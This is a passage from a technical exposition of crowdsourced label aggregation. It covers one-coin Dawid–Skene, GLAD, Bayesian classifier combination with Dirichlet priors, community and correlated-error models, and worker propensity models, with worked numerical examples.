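The Dawid–Skene loop needs only one change, to the step that estimates the matrices. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.OneCoinDawidSkene*, a documentation page for a Python labeling library, presents the one-coin version in just this way. In place of a count for every cell, the new step takes the average probability that the worker's labels are right:

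p_w = (1/n_w) Σ_i T_i(y_iw)

Here n_w is the number of items that worker w labeled, and T_i(y_iw) is the current probability that the label w gave item i is correct. To see why this is the maximum, let R be the sum. The worker's part of the log-likelihood is R log p + (n_w − R) log[(1 − p)/(K − 1)], which is largest at p = R/n_w.

Worker A's four labels in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.525, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95 of being right. The one-coin estimate is their average, 3.125/4 = 0.78. The full matrix gave 0.81 for class 1 and 0.76 for class 0, using estimated totals of 1.825 and 2.175 items respectively as divisors. The one-coin estimate divides by four, the known number of labels, so a rare class can't leave it with almost no data, as can happen with a row of the full matrix.

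Two of the earlier difficulties remain in a milder form. An accuracy estimate still never changes once it reaches exactly 0 or 1. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prevent this by keeping every estimate a small distance from both ends. With two equally common classes, the model still fits the labels equally well if we swap every worker's accuracy with their error rate, so Gao and Zhou reverse the solution if the average fitted accuracy is below one half. With three or more classes this ambiguity goes away, because exchanging two class names would move the high probabilities off the diagonal, and no single accuracy could describe the resulting matrix.

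### Estimating the accuracies from pairwise agreement

For two classes, the agreement formula for three workers gives their accuracies without iteration. Coding the labels as +1 and −1 shows why it doesn't depend on class balance. Let C₁₂ be the average product of worker 1's and worker 2's labels over the items both labeled. This equals their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate.

Write t for an item's true label and X₁ = tV₁ for worker 1's label, where V₁ is +1 if the worker is right and −1 if not. Then

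X₁X₂ = t²V₁V₂ = V₁V₂,

because t² is 1 for both classes. The true label has dropped out of the product on every single item, so it makes no difference whether half the items or 2% of them belong to class +1. The average of V₁ is 2p₁ − 1 and the errors are independent, so the earlier formulas become

C₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) and (2p₁ − 1)² = C₁₂C₁₃ / C₂₃.

Take workers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for whom 2p − 1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. They agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, so

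C₁₂ = 0.48, C₁₃ = 0.32 and C₂₃ = 0.24.

For worker 1, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so p₁ = 0.9. The same calculation for the other two workers gives p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7.

Class balance drops out of the formula only if each worker is equally accurate on both classes. Suppose three workers all behave like C, with 95% accuracy on class 0 and 60% on class 1. On a balanced set, the average product for each pair is (0.9² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.425, so the formula gives each worker an accuracy of 83%, but their real accuracy is 77.5%. The estimate is too high because the workers tend to make mistakes on the same class, which produces the same agreement rates as independent errors by more accurate workers.

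The square root doesn't determine the sign of 2p − 1, so Bonald and Combes assume only that 2p − 1 is positive on average over the workers. The sum of all the workers' values is then positive, and multiplying it by 2p₃ − 1 gives a product with the same sign as 2p₃ − 1. This product equals (2p₃ − 1)² + C₁₃ + C₂₃. If worker 3 had an accuracy of 0.3 instead of 0.7, C₁₃ and C₂₃ would be negative and the product would be 0.16 − 0.32 − 0.24 = −0.40, which correctly identifies worker 3 as worse than chance.

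Their algorithm, Triangular Estimation, compares each worker with the two others whose average product is largest in absolute value. This avoids dividing by a number near zero, the step that made the formula so unstable for the two 60% workers. The algorithm stores only running totals for each pair, so it can update its accuracy estimates as labels arrive.

Bonald and Combes prove that the method is minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from a constant factor and a logarithmic term. The proof assumes two equally common classes and workers who each label a random share of the items. It takes many items to estimate the accuracies when the comparison workers are weak. If their accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, 2p − 1 halves and equally good estimates require sixteen times as many items. Halving the share of items that each worker labels quadruples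 the number required, because two workers then have only a quarter as many items in common.

Knowing whether a worker is better or worse than chance can matter more than estimating their accuracy precisely. In one simulation with 50 workers, two are right 95% of the time, two are wrong 95% of the time, and the rest are close to guessing. EM with spectral initialization mislabeled 40% of the items. Triangular Estimation mislabeled 19%, close to the 18% achievable when the workers' accuracies are known.

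It did much worse on some real labels. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it mislabeled 38%, compared with 10% for majority vote. The 164 workers had each labeled about 6% of the questions, so if the assignment were random, two workers would have only about three questions in common, too few to estimate their agreement rate reliably.

### How many labels a target accuracy requires

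The one-coin model is simple enough for researchers to prove how its errors shrink as labels accumulate. Much of this theory depends on the average of (2p − 1)² over the crowd, where p is a worker's accuracy. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) call this average the collective quality, q, in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. If some workers are always right and the rest toss fair coins, q is the share who are always right.

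Karger and colleagues find that the number of labels each item needs to reach a target error rate ε is proportional to (1/q) log(1/ε). Majority vote can need a number proportional to (1/q²) log(1/ε). For q = 0.1, the factor multiplying log(1/ε) is then 100 instead of 10.

The crowd of experts and coin-tossers explains the difference. Among ℓ workers on an item, about qℓ are experts who all vote for the right answer. The others vote at random, typically producing a margin of about √ℓ in either direction. The majority is therefore reliable only when qℓ is well above √ℓ, that is, when ℓ is well above 1/q². If the experts are known, one of them on the item is enough. The probability that an item has no expert is (1 − q)^ℓ, or roughly e^(−qℓ), which is small once ℓ is a few times 1/q.

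The result assumes two classes, equally hard items, and workers whose accuracies are drawn independently from a distribution with an average above 50%. It also assumes a very large number of items, assigned at random so that each item gets the same number of labels and each worker labels the same number of items. Karger and colleagues prove that under these conditions their algorithm, which repeatedly reweights workers by their agreement with the others, reaches the target. They also prove that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor on every crowd of quality q.

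That constant factor is large. For q = 0.3 and a 1% error rate, the guarantee requires about 565 labels per item, while the lower bound shows only that at least seven are needed. The theorem shows how the number of labels needed grows as a crowd gets worse, but a requester can't use it to decide how many to buy.

The advantage over majority vote also depends on how much accuracy varies across workers. If m is the average of 2p − 1, then q, the average of (2p − 1)², equals m² plus the variance of 2p − 1 across workers. For two classes and n workers who label everything, Li and Yu bound the error of majority vote by exp(−nm²/2) and the error of voting with weights 2p − 1 by exp(−nq/2). The bounds differ only through the variance, so weighting gains nothing when all workers are equally accurate.

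Li and Yu's bounds also cover more than two classes and labels that are missing at random. The majority-vote bound requires the average worker to be better than chance, and the second bound assumes that the weights come from the true accuracies. The bounds are loose. For eleven workers who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives an upper limit of 14% on the error rate, but the true rate is 1.2%.

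Estimated weights need enough overlap between workers to be worth using. Karger and colleagues find a threshold at

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1,

where ℓ is the number of labels per item and r the number of items per worker. Below it, their algorithm gets worse with each round and majority vote is at least as good. They report similar behavior for EM. With three labels per item and 142 items per worker, the averages for the product pairs, q needs to be only about 0.06, which a crowd of 62% workers would reach. If each worker labeled four items, q would have to exceed 0.41, which takes a crowd of 82% workers.

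They tried this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 28 workers and 50 questions about which of two colors is closer to a third. The theory predicted a threshold of about five labels per question, and their algorithm began to beat majority vote at around eight. These numbers agree reasonably well, given that the formula was derived for very large label sets.

Karger and colleagues prove that when workers are anonymous and leave after one batch, looking at the first answers and buying more labels only for doubtful items saves no more than a constant factor in the worst case. They think a requester could save more by recognizing good workers and hiring them again, which is possible with a panel of language models but often not in an open marketplace.

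### What Gao and Zhou prove about EM

Karger and colleagues analyze their own algorithm. Gao and Zhou study EM itself, for two classes and a fixed group of n workers who label every item. They modify it slightly, with a special starting point and accuracies kept away from 0 and 1. After even one round, the share of wrong labels is at most

exp(−½ n · max(q, D)), where D = (2μ − 1) log[μ/(1 − μ)].

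Again, q is the average of (2p − 1)², and μ is the average accuracy after replacing p with 1 − p for any worker below one half. The exact bound uses a slightly smaller D because the algorithm caps the accuracies. The term q is larger when a few experts work among many guessers, and D is larger when all workers are similarly accurate. For example, if every worker is 90% accurate, q is 0.64 and D is 1.76.

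Gao and Zhou also prove that no method can improve on this exponent by more than a constant factor across all crowds with the same q or the same μ. The one-coin version of Dawid–Skene is minimax optimal in this sense, but the conditions are demanding. The number of items must be at least n² times the logarithm of the number of items, so 50 workers would each have to label more than 25,000 items. The classes must also be clearly unequal in size, because the starting point relies on the imbalance.

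The optimality depends on the model being right, and Gao and Zhou give an example where it isn't. Half the workers are 80% accurate on one type of item and guess on the other, and the remaining workers have the opposite strengths. One type of item is twice as common. The Dawid–Skene algorithm gives most of the weight to the specialists in the common type, who guess on the rest. Majority vote counts both groups equally, and its error rate falls exponentially as workers are added. With probability at least 0.3, the Dawid–Skene error rate is at least 1/(8√m) for m items, however many workers are hired. This is small (0.125% for 10,000 items), but adding workers doesn't remove it. A full confusion matrix wouldn't help, because the specialties don't correspond to the classes.

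### GLAD: one ability per worker and one difficulty per item

One common violation of the one-coin model is that some items are harder than others for everyone. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, deal with it by adding a number for each item. Their two-class model is called GLAD, for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. Worker w has an ability α_w, item i has an easiness β_i above zero, and the probability of a correct label is

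1 / (1 + e^(−α_w β_i)).

The log-odds of being right are therefore α_w β_i. An ability α_w of zero means the worker is guessing, and a negative ability means the worker tends to give the wrong answer. As β_i approaches zero, every worker's accuracy approaches 50%.

| Ability | Hard item (β = 0.5) | Middling item (β = 1) | Easy item (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.41 | 55% | 60% | 69% |

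The log-odds are also the voting weights, so a worker's vote on an item has weight α_w β_i. When the classes are equally common, β_i scales all the weights on the item equally, so it changes how probable the winning class is but not which class wins. Difficulty then affects the choice of labels only through the workers' estimated abilities, because a mistake on an item estimated to be hard counts less against a worker than a mistake on an easy one.

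Whitehill and colleagues fit GLAD with EM. The label probabilities come from Bayes' rule as before, but no simple formula gives the best abilities and difficulties, so each round searches for them by gradient ascent. Bell-shaped priors on the abilities and on the logarithm of β keep the estimates from becoming extreme. The priors matter more for items than for most workers, because an item may have only three or four labels from which to estimate its difficulty.

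A simulation shows the benefit of the extra number. Fifty workers label 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. All workers are right on the easy images, but on the hard ones good workers are right 95% of the time and bad workers 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad workers as 25 to 1, but majority vote would almost never be wrong with that many good workers, so the ratio is presumably the reverse.

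The easy images distort the weights in a model that doesn't account for image difficulty. They raise the bad workers' overall accuracy to 77%, compared with 97.5% for the good ones, so the model gives a good worker's vote about three times the weight of a bad worker's. On the hard images, where the votes differ, a good worker's vote should have eighteen times the weight.

The evidence from real labels is more limited. Whitehill and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether 160 photographs showed a smile of real enjoyment, which is difficult to judge even for trained coders. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority vote agreed with them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Their tests on real labels compare GLAD only with majority vote, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from modeling difficulty and how much from weighting the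 workers.

With more than two classes, a hard item often has one tempting wrong answer. In a set of web search results with five possible ratings, Jeong and Chung (2023), in *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing*, found that the two most common answers to each item made up 80% of all answers. Their model keeps one reliability per worker and gives each item a correct answer, a most confusing answer and a probability of telling them apart. Choosing the confusing answer therefore counts less against a worker than choosing an absurd one, whereas the one-coin model treats both mistakes alike. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, give every item its own K by K table as well as one for every worker. Three labels on an item are too few to determine its table, so the paper adds penalties that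 pull the table's entries toward zero unless the labels provide good evidence for them.

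## Adding priors: Bayesian classifier combination and its extensions

The one-coin model avoids unreliable rows by giving up the confusion matrix. Another option is to keep the matrix and add a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different error rates are before any labels arrive. Bayesian classifier combination (BCC) is the Dawid–Skene model with a prior on each row of every worker's matrix and another on the class shares. Fitting it gives a probability distribution for each unknown instead of a single best value.

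In *Bayesian Classifier Combination* (BCC), Ghahramani and Kim (2003) set out to combine computer programs that sort data into classes, though they point out that the "classifiers" can also be people. They built on a Bayesian treatment of human raters by Haitovsky, Smith and Liu. The familiar Bayesian method for combining programs was model averaging, which weights each program by the probability that it is the correct description of the data. BCC doesn't have to assume that any of the programs is correct, as Kim and Ghahramani (2012) explain in a later conference paper of the same name. It only has to learn how each program's output relates to the true label.

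### What a prior does to an estimate

The prior on a row is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter α(l) for each label l, and its density is proportional to ∏_l π(l)^(α(l) − 1). If a worker gives label l to n(l) items of the class, the likelihood of those labels is ∏_l π(l)^n(l). Multiplying the two gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α(l) + n(l). The original parameters therefore act like labels that the worker had already given, and are known as pseudo-counts. The new average for π(l) is

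[α(l) + n(l)] / Σ_j [α(j) + n(j)].

In a two-class task, pseudo-counts of 7 right and 3 wrong give a worker an initial accuracy of 70%, equivalent to ten imaginary labels. If the worker labels the first two items correctly, the estimated accuracy becomes (7 + 2)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, where maximum likelihood would give 1.0.

| Record on one class | Observed accuracy | Average with the prior | Standard deviation |
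|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right out of 2 | 0% | 58% | 14 points |
| 2 right out of 2 | 100% | 75% | 12 points |
| 20 right out of 20 | 100% | 90% | 5 points |
| 200 right out of 200 | 100% | 98.6% | under 1 point |

In a two-class vote, a worker with an accuracy of 75% gets a weight of 1.10, so the newcomer with two correct labels no longer outvotes everyone else. The prior is stronger when the pseudo-counts have a larger total. With pseudo-counts of 70 and 30, the same newcomer's estimated accuracy would be 71%, and with 0.7 and 0.3 it would be 90%.

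The standard deviation helps in deciding whom to fire. Under this prior, a worker who gets one item wrong out of three and a worker who gets ten wrong out of thirty have almost the same average accuracy, 69% and 68%, but the standard deviation is 12 points for the first and 7 for the second.

Averaging also removes the zeros that caused trouble in the 1979 data. With a flat prior, in which all four pseudo-counts are 1, the mistake that anesthetist 5 never made in 18 patients gets an average rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, so a single rating of 2 can't rule out grade 1. The most probable rate is still zero, because under a flat prior the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood. A program that reports only the most probable matrix therefore needs pseudo-counts above 1 to avoid zeros.

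### The "better than random" prior

Most versions of BCC put larger pseudo-counts on the diagonal, where the worker's label is correct. Ghahramani and Kim do this indirectly, by treating the pseudo-counts as unknown and giving them a prior that favors the diagonal. Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, fix them at 4 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, run BCC with K − 1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The accuracy that these choices assume for a new worker depends on the number of classes:

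| Pseudo-counts in each row | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 50% | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 on the diagonal, 1 elsewhere | 80% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| K − 1 on the diagonal, 1 elsewhere | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Venanzi and colleagues say their prior assumes that workers are better than random, but it is completely flat when there are two classes, as in one of their four label sets. A flat prior can also make good workers look much worse than they are when there are many classes. With 20 classes, it adds twenty imaginary labels to each row of the confusion matrix, nineteen of them wrong, so a worker who correctly labels all ten items of a class gets an estimated accuracy of 37% on that class.

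The tilt matters most for choosing between mirror-image solutions that fit equally well, such as accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% or of 90%, 60% and 60%. With pseudo-counts of 4 and 1, the prior density of a row is proportional to the cube of its accuracy, and each worker has two rows. The prior therefore favors the second solution by a factor of

(0.9/0.1)⁶ × (0.6/0.4)⁶ × (0.6/0.4)⁶ ≈ 69 million.

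If the workers really are worse than random, BCC will almost certainly return the mirror-image solution. With balanced classes, it then gets 90% of the items wrong, compared with 10% for the other solution. More labels from the same workers don't help, because the two solutions still have equal likelihood.

A few bad workers do much less harm when the rest of the crowd is good. Under the prior worth 7 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, a worker who gets all 50 items wrong has an estimated accuracy of 12%, so their votes count for the opposite class. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) rules this out with a stricter prior, which gives each worker a single reliability that can't fall below chance. A consistently wrong worker then still adds a little support to the wrong answer. The paper accepts this because marketplaces already screen out most such workers.

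Li and colleagues also show how to set a prior from the labels themselves. They give every worker the same number of imaginary past labels, with an error rate estimated from disagreement with the vote shares. For two classes this estimate cannot exceed 25%, even if every worker guesses at random, so they also try doubling it. Across 19 label sets, average accuracy rose steeply as the number of imaginary labels approached ten and then hardly changed.

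Gold items are a safer way to choose between mirror-image solutions. Ghahramani and Kim fixed the true labels of a validation set in all their reported experiments, after early trials without known labels had worked less well.

### Fitting the model

If the true labels were known, fitting BCC would only require adding counts to pseudo-counts. Because they are unknown, an exact answer requires summing over every possible assignment of classes to items, and 300 tweets with five classes have 5³⁰⁰ possible assignments. All practical methods approximate this sum.

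Gibbs sampling, the method that Ghahramani and Kim used, resembles the EM loop with random draws in place of best estimates:

1. Draw a class for each item, using the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives under the current matrices and class shares.
2. For each worker and class, count the labels on the items now in that class, add the pseudo-counts, and draw a new row from the resulting Dirichlet distribution.
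3. Draw new class shares in the same way, and go back to step 1.

The proportion of rounds that assign an item to class k estimates the probability that k is its true label. The estimates approach the exact values as the sampler runs longer, but successive rounds are similar, and it is hard to tell when there have been enough. Ghahramani and Kim ran at least 50,000 rounds, discarded the first 10,000 and kept every hundredth of the rest. Treating the pseudo-counts as unknown made each round slower, because drawing them requires proposing values and rejecting some.

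One check is to start several samplers from different places and see whether their results agree. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues ran four for each model, using a more efficient sampler in Stan. Two samplers can find the same solution with the class names exchanged, which looks like disagreement. Paun and colleagues therefore renamed the classes in each run to match a small gold sample, for instance five items per class.

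Variational inference is much faster. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, applied it to 963 images of possible supernovae that 1,705 volunteers had classified. It took 13 seconds on average, compared with 349 for Gibbs sampling. The method looks for the distribution closest to the true one among those that treat the labels as independent of the matrices and class shares. For BCC with fixed pseudo-counts, the result is the EM loop with two changes. Each round adds the pseudo-counts to the expected counts, and Bayes' rule then uses

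exp[ψ(α(l)) − ψ(Σ_j α(j))]

in place of π(l), where α now includes the data and ψ is the digamma function, roughly a logarithm for large values. This expression is the exponential of the average logarithm of π(l), and it is always below the ordinary average. For anesthetist 5's unseen mistake it is 2.6% instead of 4.5%, so a surprising label counts more heavily.

The variational approximation treats the true labels and the confusion matrices as independent, which can hide real uncertainty. For example, the estimated grade of patient 36 depends on whether anesthetist 1 ever gives a 4 to a grade 3 patient, and the estimate of that error depends in turn on the patient's grade. The approximation can't represent this link, so it tends to settle on one combination of label and matrix and give it too much probability. Like EM, it can also stop at a local optimum.

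Venanzi and colleagues fit BCC with expectation propagation, which works on one piece of the model at a time, such as the contribution of a single label. It replaces the current approximation of that piece with the exact piece, then finds the simple distribution that best matches the mean and variance of the result. It cycles through the pieces until the approximations stop changing. Expectation propagation often represents uncertainty better than variational inference does, but it is not guaranteed to converge.

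The model can be split into parts to handle large numbers of labels. Venanzi and colleagues used expectation propagation for the items and a variational method for the workers, passing results between the two methods. They fitted an extension of BCC to 722,970 labels this way in about 20 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

### Learning about one worker from the others

Plain BCC with fixed pseudo-counts gives every worker the same prior, regardless of how the rest of the crowd labels. In the original weather-tweet collection, the average worker gave 3.7 labels, so most estimated confusion matrices would stay close to that prior. For each worker, the labels from the other 460 could provide a better prior.

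The simplest approach is to give every worker the same confusion matrix. Liu and Wang call this model SingleConfusion. It has K² − 1 parameters however many workers there are, or 24 for the weather tweets instead of 9,224. Unlike majority vote, it can correct a bias that the workers share. If everyone were like worker C, who often misses class 1 but rarely votes for it wrongly, one vote of 1 would outweigh two votes of 0 on a balanced set, because the odds of class 1 would be 12 × 0.42², or about 2 to 1. But like majority vote, it gives a careless worker as much influence as an expert.

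Liu and Wang worked with trained judges who rated search results for a large search engine, and wanted to know which labels each judge confused so that they could plan further training. Their preferred model, HybridConfusion, gives every judge a separate matrix and shrinks it toward a common pattern. That pattern is the fixed prior with 4 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and isn't learned from the crowd. HybridConfusion is therefore BCC with preset pseudo-counts, although Liu and Wang present it as a compromise between the pooled and individual models.

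Even a fixed prior can greatly improve accuracy when there are few items. Liu and Wang simulated three judges and three classes with shares of 5%, 15% and 80%. With 2,000 items or more, the Dawid–Skene model was slightly more accurate than HybridConfusion, as expected, since it had generated the data. With fewer items, its accuracy fell quickly, while HybridConfusion stayed above 90%. A set of 20 items contains on average one from the rarest class. Fitting the Dawid–Skene model was about four times faster than fitting HybridConfusion.

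On real search ratings, HybridConfusion also produced matrices in which judges confused neighboring grades more often than distant ones. The prior treats all mistakes alike, so this pattern must have come from the ratings.

A hierarchical model learns the pattern that workers have in common. In the version that Paun and colleagues tested, each entry of a worker's matrix has a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores in each row into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The scores vary around a crowd average, with a spread that the model also estimates. If the estimated spread is close to zero, all workers have nearly the same matrix, as in SingleConfusion. If it is very large, each worker's matrix is estimated almost entirely from that worker's own labels, as in the Dawid–Skene model.

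For example, suppose two crowds work on a two-class task, and both have average log-odds of 1.4 for a correct answer, which corresponds to 80% accuracy. In the first crowd, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of workers are between 71% and 87% accurate. In the second, the standard deviation is 2, so about two thirds are between 35% and 97% accurate. If a new worker gets the first two items wrong, their estimated accuracy falls from 79% to 73% in the first crowd, but from 70% to 31% in the second. The estimate falls less in the first crowd because nearly everyone there is competent, so two mistakes are more likely to be bad luck.

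Paun and colleagues also tested a hierarchical model that subtracts an item's difficulty from the worker's scores. They couldn't fit it to the labels from *Phrase Detectives*, an online language game, because each item had too few labels.

On data from the same game, the hierarchical Dawid–Skene model did worse than the version without sharing. A few very good players supplied most of the labels, and a large number of much weaker players supplied the rest. A single bell-shaped distribution describes two such groups badly because its center lies where there are few players. Paun and colleagues suggest a prior with more than one peak.

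### Communities of similar workers

Venanzi and colleagues had already built such a model, CommunityBCC (CBCC). It assumes that the crowd consists of a few communities, each with its own confusion matrix, and that each worker's matrix differs slightly from their community's. Fitting the model estimates the communities' matrices, each worker's membership and the true labels together. Simpson and colleagues had also found groups among the supernova volunteers, including one that almost always answered "not a supernova", but they looked for them only after fitting BCC, so the groups couldn't improve the labels.

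Venanzi and colleagues choose the number of communities by fitting the model with several values and comparing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the unknowns. Extra communities raise the marginal likelihood only if they explain the labels well enough to make up for the added flexibility.

One of their label sets asked workers which of two pages of search results was better, with "no preference" as a third option. The model found four communities: 4% of workers were accurate, about 15% were mostly accurate, 47% nearly always picked a side, and 34% nearly always said they had no preference. Some of these workers may not have been trying. Venanzi and colleagues address this in their later time-sensitive model by giving each worker a separate propensity.

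Each worker's confusion matrix is very close to their community's. Venanzi and colleagues set the standard deviation of a worker's scores around the community's at 0.1. In a two-class task where the community's accuracy is 80%, about two thirds of its members would have accuracies between 78% and 82%. The estimated matrix for a worker with thousands of labels can still move away from the community's, but for most workers, fitting the model mainly means choosing one of a few matrices.

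In another extension, Simpson and colleagues let a worker's confusion matrix drift slightly with each label, so the estimate at any given moment draws on both earlier and later labels. This suits volunteers who improve with practice, but it requires more data from each worker.

### Between one number and a full matrix

A prior changes how many numbers the labels really have to determine. The average for a row is a weighted mean of the prior's proportions and the worker's own, with weight n/(n + S) on the worker's, where n is the number of labels in the row and S the total of the pseudo-counts. Multiplying this weight by the number of free entries gives a rough count of how many numbers the worker's own labels determine. For five classes and Liu and Wang's prior, S is 8 and the full matrix has 20 free entries. If the labels are spread evenly over the classes, and the true labels are known,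 the count is:

| Labels from the worker | Labels per row | Weight on the worker's own labels | Effective numbers, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 0.74 | 8% | 1.7 |
| 55 | 11 | 58% | 11.6 |
| 448 | 89.6 | 92% | 18.4 |

So the same model can be almost as simple as the one-coin model for workers who label few items and almost as detailed as Dawid–Skene for workers who label many.

Even with a prior, BCC is less simple than a one-coin model because it estimates each row of a worker's confusion matrix separately. Suppose a worker has labeled 20 out of 20 items of a common class correctly and has seen none of a rare class. With pseudo-counts of 7 correct and 3 incorrect labels, BCC estimates the worker's accuracy at 90% on the common class and leaves it at the prior's 70% on the rare one. A one-coin model with the same prior would use 90% for both. Simpson and colleagues defend separate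 rows by arguing that skill on one class doesn't always carry over to another. The hierarchical Dawid–Skene model also keeps each worker's rows separate, although it shares information between workers.

Grouping workers into communities does connect the rows of a worker's confusion matrix. Suppose there are two equally large communities, one 90% accurate on both classes and the other guessing at random. A worker who labels 20 out of 20 items of the common class correctly is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, times as likely to belong to the first community as to the second. The estimate of their accuracy on the rare class therefore rises to about 90%, even though they have labelled no items of that class.

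The prior can also connect the rows directly if it is centered on the worker's own one-coin matrix. Each row then gets pseudo-counts of S × p_w on the diagonal and S × (1 − p_w)/(K − 1) elsewhere, and the model estimates p_w along with everything else. As S grows very large, this becomes the one-coin model, with one number per worker, and as S approaches zero, the prior has less influence on the rows of the full matrix.

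### Correlated errors: splitting classes into subtypes

This sharing does not change the conditional independence assumption. Two workers in the same community have similar error rates, but the model still treats their mistakes on any one item as unrelated.

Ghahramani and Kim tried to model dependence directly, with a parameter for each pair of classifiers that measures how strongly their outputs are associated. The time needed to compute the probabilities exactly grows exponentially with the number of classifiers. Twenty workers on a two-class task can produce 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of labels, and exact computation is infeasible for the 461 workers of the weather-tweet collection. The fits were also slow to converge, and they didn't produce sensible values on a small, unbalanced set of DNA data.

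Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, avoid the pairwise numbers. Their enhanced Bayesian classifier combination (EBCC) divides each class into several unobserved subtypes and gives every worker a separate row of error rates for each one. (Ghahramani and Kim had used the same name for a simpler model that divides items into easy and hard.) If τ_k(m) is the share of class k that belongs to subtype m, the probability of an item's labels, given class k, is

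Σ_m τ_k(m) ∏_w π_w(k, m, y_w).

Workers are independent within a subtype but not within a class. Suppose 80% of class 1 items are typical, and every worker is right on them 95% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and workers are right on only 20% of those. Overall accuracy on the class is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%. If one worker gets a class 1 item wrong, the item is probably misleading, and the chance that a second worker is wrong too rises from 20% to 65%. Three workers are all wrong with probability

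0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1025,

compared with 0.2³ = 0.008 under conditional independence.

This makes unanimous votes less convincing. Suppose the classes are equally common and workers are also 80% accurate on class 0, which has no subtypes. After three votes of 0, the Dawid–Skene model would give class 0 a probability of 98.5%. With the misleading subtype, the odds are 0.512 to 0.1025, so the probability is 83%.

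EBCC can handle large crowds because it has no term for each pair of workers. If a worker didn't label an item, that worker's factor drops out of the product, whereas Li and colleagues note that earlier models of correlation handled missing labels poorly. They fit EBCC with variational inference. However, EBCC needs a larger matrix for each worker. With five classes and three subtypes in each, a worker has 60 free parameters instead of 20, so the estimates depend even more on the priors.

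Subtypes can't separate the misleading class 1 items from the class 0 items in this example. Each worker answers 0 with probability 80% on both, so no amount of labeling by these workers can tell the two groups apart. EBCC could describe the misleading items correctly, but identifying them requires gold items or workers who are not misled.

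## Separating effort from skill: propensity and spam models

A confusion matrix describes how often a worker is wrong but not why. A worker who reads every item but finds the task hard can have the same error rates as a skilled worker who clicks through half of them without reading. A requester might want to train the first worker and stop hiring the second. Several models therefore give each worker a propensity, ψ, the probability that the worker makes a valid attempt at an item instead of answering without regard to it.

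### A switch for every label

Venanzi and colleagues add this number to BCC. In their BCCPropensity model, each label comes about in two steps:

1. A hidden switch is on with probability ψ_w, independently for every label that worker w gives.
2. If the switch is on, the worker draws the label from their confusion matrix π_w, using the row for the item's true class. If it is off, they draw it from a distribution s, which is the same for every class and every worker.

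Take a worker who tries half the time and is right on 90% of the items they try, in a two-class task where s = (0.2, 0.8), so careless answers are mostly 2s. On an item of class 1, this worker answers 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. In general, the probability of label l on an item of class k is

M_w(k, l) = ψ_w π_w(k, l) + (1 − ψ_w) s(l),

which gives the following averaged matrix:

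| True class | Worker answers 1 | Worker answers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The model draws the switch independently for each label, so the probability of a set of labels depends on ψ, π and s only through the averaged matrices. A plain Dawid–Skene model with the same matrices would fit the labels equally well and infer the same classes. If workers stop trying for long stretches, the order of their labels contains further evidence that the model doesn't use.

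Many combinations of effort and skill lead to the same averaged matrix. With s fixed at (0.2, 0.8), these all do:

| Propensity ψ | Accuracy on class 1 when trying | Accuracy on class 2 when trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 87% |
| 1.00 | 55% | 85% |

The labels rule out a propensity below 0.44, because π would then need a negative entry. Above that limit, they can't distinguish a skilled worker who often doesn't try from a mediocre one who always does, because they determine only the product of propensity and skill. Subtracting one row of the averaged matrix from another cancels s and leaves ψ times the difference between the corresponding rows of π. In the example, this is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.4, which equals 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1).

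Sharing s among the workers helps resolve the ambiguity only when the model also has priors. Without them, one can always set every ψ to 1 and use the averaged matrices as the confusion matrices. Suppose several workers clearly draw their answers from (0.2, 0.8), and a new worker's labels on class 1 items follow a similar distribution. A low ψ explains this with one unusual parameter value. It also lowers the worker's estimated accuracy on class 2, which plain BCC would estimate separately.

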